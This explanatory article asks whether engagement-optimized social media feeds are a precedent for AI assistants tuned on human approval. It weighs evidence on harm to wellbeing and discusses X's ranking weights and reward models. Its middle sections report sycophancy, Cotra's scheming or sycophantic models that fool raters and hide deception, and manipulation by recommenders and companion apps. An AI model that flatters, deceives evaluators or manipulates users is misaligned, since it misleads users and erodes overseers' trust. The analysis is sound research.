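# Engagement-Optimized Social Media and Wellbeing as a Precedent for Approval-Optimizing AI

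## How feeds and assistants are tuned to clicks and ratings

Engagement optimization means choosing what a product shows to maximize predicted clicks, viewing time, reactions or return visits. Almost every large social media platform orders its feed this way. Approval optimization means training or selecting an AI system so that people, or models that predict people's ratings, rate its answers highly. It is one part of how assistants such as ChatGPT are made. Critics of social media argue that engagement optimization has made users more anxious, more depressed or otherwise worse off. Some of them expect approval optimization to do the same on a larger scale as assistants grow more capable. Other researchers think the harm to social media users is small or unproven, or that assistants differ too much from feeds for the comparison to hold.

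### Scoring a feed

A social media app has far more posts than its user will read, so its software has to rank them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes the usual method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A quick pass cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each one, based on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. The posts with the highest predicted engagement go to the top.

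Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and the company still releases its ranking code. In the description that accompanies the May 2026 release, X (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability the model predicts for every post. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, and also muting, blocking and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

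score of a post = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights. In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) relayed the main positive weights in the August code: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

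Suppose the app must rank two posts for one user: a friend's wedding photograph and a local columnist's complaint about a parking scheme. This example uses X's own weights and hypothetical probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Probability, photograph | Probability, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Score** | | **0.16** | **0.24** |

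The photograph scores 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.16 and the complaint 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.24, so the complaint ranks first. If an engineer cuts the weight on replies from 5 to 1, the photograph falls to 0.12 and the complaint to 0.08, so the photograph ranks first. The order switches at a reply weight of about 2.3. Neither the user's tastes nor the predictions have changed. X makes a similar adjustment. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 on original posts when author and reader follow each other. If the user and the friend with the wedding photograph followed each other, the photograph would score 0.31 and rank above the complaint.

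X multiplies the predicted chance that a viewer will report a post by a weight of −234, however many reports the post already has. A circulating claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. Reports are rare, so their tiny probabilities need a large weight to affect the ranking at all. Other rules then adjust the score; for instance, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score. The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the releases, Mick put the like weight at 0.708 by December 2026 and reported that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

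### Clicks as a proxy

Platforms want advertising revenue and users who come back. Narayanan points out that neither goal helps software decide what to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace next year's revenue to a single post. Reactions to a post, however, arrive immediately, and the platform gets this feedback on every post it shows. Companies therefore maximize engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want.

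A proxy goes wrong when somebody finds a way to raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which is harder to raise with a thumbnail but is still a proxy.

Platforms also tend to favour the reactions that take users the least effort, because those are the most plentiful. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more of them. Narayanan objects that such effortless signals reflect impulse. A user may dwell on an angry video and regret it later, but the time spent still counts in the video's favour. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of any term for pausing over a post.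 X's model now predicts those pauses, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is building models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. Finishing a long article may well be a better sign of value than a reflexive like, but it is further from anything the user chose to tell the platform.

Companies check their proxies with A/B tests. They give a random group of users a changed ranking and compare how often that group and a control group open the app. Such a test can show that people tire of a feed within days, but it seldom runs long enough to show regrets that develop more slowly. Narayanan reports that Facebook ran a long test on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

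Even if the proxy tracked the company's aim perfectly, that aim would still differ from the user's good. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell, which puts advertisers first and users second. But incentives alone don't show that feeds are bad for users. A café also profits from return visits, often by serving good coffee. We need evidence about a feed's users to tell whether they return because it benefits them, as a good café does, or because it encourages compulsive use, as a slot machine does.

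### Training an assistant on preferences

An assistant composes its answers, so developers have no stock of posts to rank and must change the writer instead. They begin with a language model that has learned to predict text, then train it to imitate good answers. Approval comes in at the next step. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From a large collection of such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r, on the assumption that

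P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1.1 gives 75%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, developers adjust r until the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. If three raters in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

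The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. This means r ranks answers by expected preference without marking a level at which an answer becomes good. It also doesn't contain the raters' reasons. The gap is 1.1 whether people preferred A for its accuracy or because it agreed with them, which is why sycophancy is a worry. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.

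Developers then use r to score the assistant's answers and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because r is reliable only on answers similar to those that people compared.

Ordinary users' reactions also influence assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also runs A/B tests before a release, giving the candidate model to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

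Meta has used retention data to decide which reactions to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports which first-day reactions to the Meta AI assistant were correlated with a user still being active 8 to 14 days later. A thumbs-up ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, which would raise a 50% chance to about 51%. "Love" reactions had the strongest positive link. The researchers had noticed that users tended to give them to encouraging and positive responses, and they trained a reward model to predict them. These are only correlations, and users who gave "Love" reactions on the first day might have stayed anyway.

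Meta has fully optimized one family of chatbots for engagement, the same kind of quantity that feeds are tuned to increase. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings using the formula above. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and the developers used both predictions to select training examples. They then ran seven-day A/B tests on new releases. Seven of eight beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth.

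General-purpose assistants are tuned for more than approval. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, the company's written principles for how its models should behave, as well as whether users like it. Software can check some of these without anyone's opinion, by running a program against its tests or comparing a sum with the known result. Nie and colleagues contrast developers of utility assistants, who have such verifiable rewards, with developers of social chatbots, who work towards ambiguous and subjective objectives. OpenAI writes that the relative weighting of its signals shapes the model's final behaviour, but does not give their weights.

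### Where the two systems part

Companies tune both feeds and assistants to maximize a model's prediction of how people will react, such as by clicking or giving a high rating. This tuning favors anything that raises the prediction, including behavior that nobody intended.

Training changes what an assistant writes, while a feed selects among posts that other people wrote and affects their writing only indirectly, as creators learn what gets shown. A feed also bases its predictions about each user on that user's history, whereas a reward model usually predicts what raters in general prefer. Many of those raters are paid annotators judging somebody else's conversation.

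Rating a response involves some judgement, though often a hasty one, while pausing over a video may involve none. Approval should therefore be closer than engagement to reflective judgement, meaning what people say, after thinking about it, that they want or were glad of. But a gap remains, since a thumbs-up given ten seconds after a piece of advice cannot show how the advice turned out.

### Measuring wellbeing

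To find out how people's lives are going, which clicks and ratings don't measure, researchers mostly ask them. They measure happiness by asking about mood, either over recent weeks or at random moments by text message. They measure depression and anxiety by counting symptoms. People who fill in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, report how often nine problems, such as poor sleep or little interest in doing things, have bothered them over the past two weeks. They score each problem from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. For life satisfaction, people rate their life as a whole, typically from 0 to 10. These measures can change independently. An evening of funny videos, for example, may lift someone's mood without changing their satisfaction with life. Many studies average several of these measures into an index.

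Because the scales differ, researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores between people. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point and an effect of 0.3 SD is six tenths. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.05 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, a change that would be very hard to detect in any one life. An improvement of 0.3 SD moves them to the 62nd.

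A small average effect can still harm many people. In a population where 10% score above the threshold for likely depression, the share would rise to 10.9% if everyone's symptoms worsened by 0.05 SD, and to 16.3% if they worsened by 0.3 SD. Among 100 million users, the smaller shift would put about 900,000 more people over the threshold. The same average can also result from different patterns of harm. An average effect of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone got slightly worse, or that one person in ten got worse by 0.5 SD and the rest did not change. A company or regulator would want to respond differently to each.

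The argument from social media to AI rests on two questions. One is whether tuning feeds to clicks harmed users. This is narrower than asking whether social media harmed them, since lost sleep or envy of other people's holidays could hurt users however posts were ordered. The tuning is responsible only for any harm beyond what users would have experienced under another ranking.

The other question is whether the same cause would operate in AI, and even strong proof that social media harms its users does not answer it. If the harm came from maximizing reactions that people later regret, an assistant trained on quick ratings shares the cause. If it came from comparison with peers, such an assistant may involve little of it. Evidence that feeds are harmless would not show that assistants are harmless either, because an assistant can tell a user that a bad plan is good, which a feed cannot do.

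## The view that engagement tuning harmed users and AI will repeat it

Tristan Harris, the best-known critic of engagement optimization, first made the case against it while working at Google. In 2013 he sent about ten colleagues a slide deck called *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*. In Stanford eCorner's *Questioning What You Do* (2024), he recalls finding 150 people viewing it at once the next morning and 450 later that day. Colleagues raised it with Google co-founder Larry Page in three meetings. The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the deck's transcript in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*.

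Harris complained that a few designers at Google, Apple and Facebook shaped how millions of people spent their attention, and that their products exploited weaknesses that "make us act against our better judgment". People misjudge how long things take. For example, a user opens a notification to see one tagged photo and loses twenty minutes to Facebook. People also keep checking when rewards come unpredictably, worry about missing something if they stop, act without thinking when the next item is one flick away, and choose worse under stress. Harris proposed modest remedies, such as batching notifications into digests and warning users how much time a click would take.

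He thought Google was well placed to lead because its main business was answering searches and "getting people on with their lives". But Google also owned YouTube, and one of the deck's examples is a related video that keeps someone up until three in the morning.

In *An ethical attention economy* (2015), a talk at the research institute Data & Society, Harris proposed a certificate for technology, like an organic food label, that would rate products on "Time Well Spent" instead of time spent. He left Google in 2016 to campaign under that name. According to a biography from Deutsche Telekom, Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a design goal for Facebook in January 2018, and Apple and Google launched tools for limiting phone use that May. The campaign became the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Harris co-founded. Others have since made narrower charges, notably Jonathan Haidt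 and Zach Rausch, who hold that social media damaged adolescents' mental health. Critics also cite an internal Meta study of people who stopped using Facebook.

### From selling attention to harming users

The persuasive-design argument has four steps:

1. Platforms sell attention, so they try to capture as much of it as they can.
2. The methods that capture the most attention work on impulse.
3. The user's considered aims, such as sleeping or seeing friends, are missing from the quantity that the platform maximizes.
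4. Impulse therefore wins wherever it conflicts with those aims, and users end up worse off.

In *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017), a talk at Stanford, Harris advised judging companies by what they are beholden to and ignoring their stated missions. He argued that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that gives up an effective trick loses users' time to rivals that keep it. He therefore appealed to a firm as large as Google and thought start-ups were too small to help. He also included Netflix in his criticism, and Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying that its "stated goal is to eat into sleep". Netflix carried no advertising then, so if Harris was right about it, a subscription business can have much the same motive as one that sells advertisements. This matters for AI assistants sold by monthly subscription.

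Established platforms use many signals and typically don't aim simply to maximize short-run engagement, according to an expert on ranking whose testimony the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) published. X's negative weights on blocking and reporting fit that description. A platform that gives up some clicks today to keep its users next year still seeks their attention, but it has a reason to avoid annoying them.

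The methods are easier to document. Harris argues that slot machines are so hard to leave because they pay out unpredictably. Pulling down a screen to refresh it offers the same kind of gamble. He told PBS that Twitter's short delay before showing the number of new notifications lets anticipation build. Infinite scrolling removes the point where a reader would stop and decide whether to continue, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer acts. His 2016 essay *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds* includes both among its ten "hijacks", along with social reciprocity, the feeling that one owes a reply to anybody who has made contact. In his 2017 TED talk, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*, Harris pointed to Snapchat's streaks, which count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages. A streak ends if either friend misses a day, so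 each has a small duty to the other.

Several of these methods have little to do with how a feed ranks posts. Harris's first example of a slot machine was email, which arrives unpredictably even in an inbox sorted by time. If unpredictable rewards cause the harm, a chronological feed would cause some of it too. Changing the ranking formula also wouldn't remove autoplay or infinite scrolling. So the persuasive-design argument could be right that the apps harm users, even if ranking causes only a small part of the harm.

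*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that engagement measures leave out users' long-term cognitive health and the welfare of people who never use the platform, so if envy increases scrolling, "the system learns envy".

But an aim left out of the objective doesn't necessarily suffer. The argument depends on ranking by predicted clicks differing markedly from ranking by what users value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. It describes a study of X's feed in which reading users' behavior more accurately moved the feed further from what they cared about. Whether such a gap makes people unhappier is a separate question, which experiments that change people's feeds or pay them to quit can test.

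*Reclaiming the social in social media* (2026) does not rely on those results. It treats the extent of harm as an open debate and claims only that competition for attention has undermined the platforms' social purpose, for example by replacing friends with parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that audiences form with performers. A finding that feeds leave average happiness unchanged would not refute this claim, but the claim would also give much weaker grounds for alarm about AI.

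### Russell's claim that feeds change their users

In *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), Harris linked fears of a future runaway AI to technology that already extracts attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", in a tweet that the newsletter jasmi.news quotes. A misaligned system pursues something other than what people want from it.

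Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). Harris had accused products of exploiting weaknesses that users already have, and Russell went further by claiming that feeds change the users themselves. He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he says, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making users more extreme. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

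A made-up example shows how this could increase clicks. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of angry political ones, and the app has 100 posts to show. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click shows gardening every time and gets about 30 clicks. Now suppose that seeing ten political posts would make this user click on half of all later ones. Showing only politics would then get 2 clicks from the first ten posts and 45 from the other ninety, for a total of 47, so a system that maximizes total clicks would show politics. If the system can return to gardening whenever the first ten posts don't change the user, trying politics first increases expected clicks as long as it works on more than one user in eighteen.

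The example assumes the system knows what effect ten political posts will have, but a real system would have to learn this from noisy data. The forum post gives this as a reason to doubt that feeds were already changing people. It argues that any gain from altering users' tastes would be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already liked. The post also distinguishes changing a preference from supplying information. A viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its videos for months without any change in taste.

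Russell's passage was an argument and reported no measurements of real users. In a World Economic Forum podcast recorded around the time of his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he said that the platforms held the relevant data and that the outside evidence was suggestive but "not conclusive". He said the algorithms had learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built", though he thought the companies had not intended it. He inferred that better AI systems would do worse damage, because a feed represents each person only as a history of clicks, while a system that understood human psychology could manipulate people far more effectively.

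Russell then studied the incentive in simulation with Carroll, Dragan and another colleague. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes artificial users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement made those tastes converge, and one that maximized only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers judged the shifts by how much less users would have liked the same items if their tastes had developed without the recommender's influence. One way they approximated those uninfluenced tastes was with a feed of random items. By this measure, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than one penalized for shifting tastes.

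The simulation shows that the incentive exists if people's tastes change the way the model assumes, but Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The risk also depends on how far ahead real feeds optimize. X's formula scores one post at a time, so it optimizes for the short term. But if staff choose the weights by testing which ones bring users back, they could still unintentionally favor weights that change users more slowly.

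People can also resist the influence of recommendations. In another simulation, from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended up with opinions distributed much like the recommendations, while those who clicked less and less kept their original opinions.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned Americans on X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who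 stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it.

So a feed algorithm can change what people think, which is part of what Russell claimed. The rest of his account has less support. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether users became more predictable, and they found no significant effect on hostility between the parties, partisanship or wellbeing. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. These new sources of posts could explain much of the shift without any deeper change in taste, as in the example of the YouTube channel.

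### Cotra and Christiano on approval and measurement

Two other well-known arguments about AI resemble the critique of feeds but don't rest on it. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they come across, so three kinds of candidate can pass the interview: "Saints", who want to help; "Sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and "Schemers", who have plans of their own.

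Human raters are in the child's position when they train an AI that knows more than they do. If they can't tell good behavior from behavior that only looks good, they will reward both equally. Training might therefore produce a model that "very literally and single-mindedly" pursues approval. Such a model might put a customer's savings into a Ponzi scheme because the reported returns look excellent. People who discover the fraud will give the model a low rating, but this could teach it either to be honest or to hide its deception better, and Cotra thinks it would be hard to know which.

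Her closest example to a feed is a hypothetical model that writes news stories, wins approval when many people read them, and learns to fabricate outrage. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on how feeds affected people. The disagreement she describes is about how training generalizes. Optimists, unlike pessimists, expect that rewarding honest answers to questions people can check will produce honesty on questions they can't. Feeds offer almost no evidence on this, because nobody trains a feed to answer questions honestly.

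Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading somebody, but badly for goals such as helping that person figure out what is true. Machine learning lets companies and governments search through vastly more strategies, so he expects the gap between the two kinds of goals to widen. He expects people to correct flawed metrics for a while, much as YouTube replaced clicks with watch time. Eventually, he argues, the corrections will become too complicated for human reasoning and will have to rely on trial and error themselves.

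Christiano also contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life, a distinction that bears directly on proposals to repair feeds. On his view, a platform that tuned its feed to wellbeing surveys would be using a better proxy than engagement, but a powerful enough system could still exploit it.

Christiano doesn't mention social media either, but he predicts that there may be no single point at which everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. More than a decade of dispute about feeds fits that prediction, but we'd expect the same dispute if the harm were small. The precedent therefore matters most to Russell's argument, because he presents feeds as a case where the failure has already happened. If feeds turned out to be harmless, he would lose his main example, but Cotra's concern that raters can be fooled would still stand.

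### From attention to attachment

Since 2025 the campaign against engagement optimization has turned to chatbots. In March 2025, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted that chatbots would become more engaging than social media feeds because they adapt to each user, speak in realistic voices and nearly always affirm what the user says. That October, Project Liberty's *AI's shift to the intimacy economy* credited the Center for Humane Technology with anticipating the change.

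The Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) argues that social media turned people's focus into a commodity and that chatbots are doing the same to their capacity for bonding, in what it calls the "attachment economy." A companion article, *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, sets out the views of the researcher Zak Stein. It calls social media "our first mass experiment with AI" and blames it for loneliness, political polarization and fractured attention, without acknowledging that the evidence on all three is unsettled.

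Stein thinks news stories about chatbot users who lose touch with reality distract from a more common problem. He argues that many more people will come to prefer confiding in a machine to confiding in friends or parents, without ever qualifying for a diagnosis. He compares capturing attention to substance abuse and capturing attachment to a bad relationship, so he thinks simply cutting somebody off from a chatbot is the wrong remedy. He wants AI tools that stick to one subject, are designed to be duller than people, and leave praise to teachers and parents.

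The evidence for this is still thin. Stein has analyzed dozens of cases and read the transcripts. This can establish that some people came to harm while using chatbots, but not how common that is or how many of them would have become ill anyway. His explanation, that hours spent reading the feelings of something that has none weaken a person's grip on reality, is a hypothesis. A therapist who commented on the article argued that loneliness came first and created the market for AI companions, which then speed up the problem.

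The design of companion apps is better documented. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of several such apps, found messages that claimed closeness from the start, invited users to disclose personal things and expressed concern when they had been away. Three of the apps had relationship levels, and one, Paradot, awarded "relationship points". These methods recognizably derive from those on Harris's list. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that apps can also keep users by making them feel responsible for the AI, so that leaving it seems unkind. The paper predicts that simulated distress will hold attached users longest, but researchers have not yet tested this. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls dependency a predictable outcome when people who lack care turn to systems designed to encourage attachment, though studies of users are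 needed to establish how often it happens.

Extending the argument from companion apps to general assistants requires a similar commercial motive. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the company had one when it put advertisements in ChatGPT. She resigned in February 2026 and accused OpenAI of repeating Facebook's mistakes in a New York Times essay, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. Users can tell ChatGPT directly what a social media feed has to infer from clicks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig did not object to advertising as such but worried that using what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs to sell things would invite manipulation.

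Some critics of chatbots don't rely on the social media precedent. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) object that general-purpose chatbots give one authoritative-sounding answer, seldom signal that it is open to dispute, and often follow it with a question offering several next steps. They expect users to lose skills and judgement as a result, which could happen even if a company wasn't trying to hold their attention.

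The Center cites social media as a reason to act now, arguing that researchers spent a decade studying the harms while a generation suffered them. American legislators have moved faster this time. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures in 2026, 16 of which became law.

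## The views that the harm is unproven or will not carry over

People who argue for acting early on chatbots assume that social media harmed its users and that chatbots will harm theirs in much the same way. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, rejects the first assumption because he thinks researchers have yet to show that social media damages mental health at all. Others accept that feeds did some harm but blame features that an AI assistant can do without, such as advertising and networks of friends. OpenAI has defended ChatGPT with a similar argument.

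Skeptics can argue that if feeds made most users miserable, more of them would leave. Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024), in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, put Facebook's monthly users at 3.1 billion, YouTube's at 2.5 billion and Instagram's at 2 billion. These people know the products well and could delete them at any time. Many demand large payments to stop using them, although Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, found that Facebook users valued it less after four weeks away. But the skeptics' argument only works for harm that people can notice and trace to its cause, and a user whose mood has slipped by 0.05 SD over several years probably can't do either.

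### Radio, comics and the panic cycle

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and had more trouble eating and sleeping, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The psychologist Amy Orben points out in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that many parents today would be delighted if radio plays replaced their children's phones.

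In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Adolescents were still aggressive afterward, and people later blamed video games, YouTube and song lyrics instead.

Orben thinks these episodes follow a cycle. People link a new technology to a social problem that already worries them, usually one involving young people. Politicians gain attention by taking up the cause, then ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether smartphones cause depression. They gradually learn to ask which uses affect which people, but by then the public has begun to worry about a newer technology.

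In *Like this meta-analysis*, Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies of screens and mental health. They concluded that screens, including smartphones and social media, play little role in mental health problems, and that concern about them had no better basis than the earlier concern about video games.

If people sounded just as worried about radio, that is a good reason to discount alarm about Instagram as evidence of harm, but a weaker reason to think Instagram is harmless. On Orben's account, the old alarms faded because a newer technology came along, and research seldom settled them. The list of panics is also selective, because it leaves out early warnings that proved right, such as those about tobacco. And a radio station broadcast the same drama to everybody, whereas a feed adjusts to each user's reactions, which is what critics of engagement optimization object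 to.

Orben expects a harmful new technology to arrive sooner or later, and she worries that society will have built too much around it to change course by the time the evidence is in. She therefore suggests that governments act earlier on incomplete evidence, then monitor the results and correct their mistakes. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* objects that talk of moral panic distracts from safety risks in the products themselves.

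### Small effects

Skeptics have good reasons to distrust much of the research on social media because it is correlational. Unhappy people may turn to their phones, and a pandemic or money trouble at home can increase both scrolling and distress. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 prominent reviews of research on young people. They report that the link between social media and poor mental health weakens in studies that account for how participants were doing at the start. If social media were the main cause, the link should weaken less.

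Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to quit. The largest experiment paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), a Reason magazine article, reports that emotional state improved by about 0.06 SD among those who left Facebook and 0.04 SD among those who left Instagram. Ferguson told Nicastro that psychologists can't reliably tell effects below 0.21 SD from noise, and that people would begin to notice a change only at about 0.41 SD.

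The 0.21 threshold makes more sense for surveys than for experiments. In a survey, almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so a large enough sample will turn up links that are statistically significant but meaningless. Random assignment removes most of those links. The remaining sources of error are chance, which matters less as the sample grows, and flaws in how the experiment was run, which a larger sample doesn't fix. An effect of 0.06 SD in a large experiment could therefore be real. Ferguson's other threshold is about what one person would notice, not the effect on a whole population.

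Ferguson also pooled 27 experiments in 2024. According to After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, he found an average benefit of 0.088 SD from cutting back on social media, with a confidence interval that just included zero. He concluded that such experiments should not be used to link social media with mental health. But if the interval is symmetric, it also extends to about 0.18 SD, so his data fit a benefit of that size about as well as they fit no benefit.

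Rausch and Haidt argue in After Babel that correcting errors in Ferguson's data makes the result statistically significant. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalyzed the same experiments and also reported benefits in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an average effect near 0.09 SD is small whether or not it is statistically significant. *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* adds that an average near zero can conceal real harm in some studies and real benefit in others.

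### Expecting to feel better

Skeptics argue that participants' expectations alone could produce gains as small as those in the 2020 experiment. Patients in a drug trial usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but people who quit Instagram know they have quit. Someone who has read for years that social media is bad for them, and then gives it up for a week, can guess what answers the researchers expect on the closing questionnaire.

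In a study in JAMA Network Open, 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 could choose to spend a week off social media, and those who did reported less anxiety, depression and insomnia. The largest effect was 0.44 SD, several times what the randomized experiment found. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, reviewed the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *A week without social media can reduce mental health symptoms* (2025). He objected that the most hopeful people would have volunteered for the break and that there was no control group, so the participants might have improved anyway. He thinks people who are already unhappy with their use could benefit from cutting down, but he expects almost no effect in the general population.

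Some researchers have tried to deal with the problem by giving the control group a task too. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, Van Wezel and colleagues (2021) asked one group to halve its time on four apps and the other to cut its screen time by only 10%. They found no difference in wellbeing.

Walsh and colleagues randomly assigned students to spend about eight days limiting their phone use, not using social media, saving water, or carrying on as normal. They analyzed results from 338 students. The social media group cut its use by 68 minutes a day but still averaged 50 minutes a day. Compared with the water-saving and no-change groups combined, these students improved only in how well they paid attention to the present moment. Compared with the no-change group alone, they were in a worse mood. The students who limited their phone use gained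 in life satisfaction and self-esteem and felt less lonely, even compared with those who saved water.

Saving water controls for the satisfaction of sticking to a worthwhile task, but not for participants' expectations. Hardly anyone expects shorter showers to reduce loneliness, so expectation could still explain the phone group's gains. It is a weaker explanation for why students who gave up social media, which has at least as bad a reputation, gained so little. Perhaps after a week they missed the apps but hadn't yet replaced them with anything better. The experiment was also likely to miss any effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so we can't use it to judge whether effects as small as those in the 2020 experiment are real.

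*Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review that pooled ten experiments on complete abstinence, with 4,674 participants. The review found no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction. If people who quit expect to feel better, experiments should exaggerate the benefit, so finding none is stronger evidence against a benefit.

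But some people expect to feel left out when they quit, which would bias their answers the other way. Others don't really quit. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes three studies that mostly asked people to keep to 30 minutes a day. Only 10% of the 346 people with a limit kept to it in even one week. Their wellbeing didn't improve, but this is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had complied.

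### Who has to prove what

Expert bodies have reached different conclusions from this research. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three American reports on social media and adolescents and found that they shared fewer than 1% of their sources. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The Surgeon General's office concluded that there was too little evidence to call the platforms safe and recommended limiting children's access.

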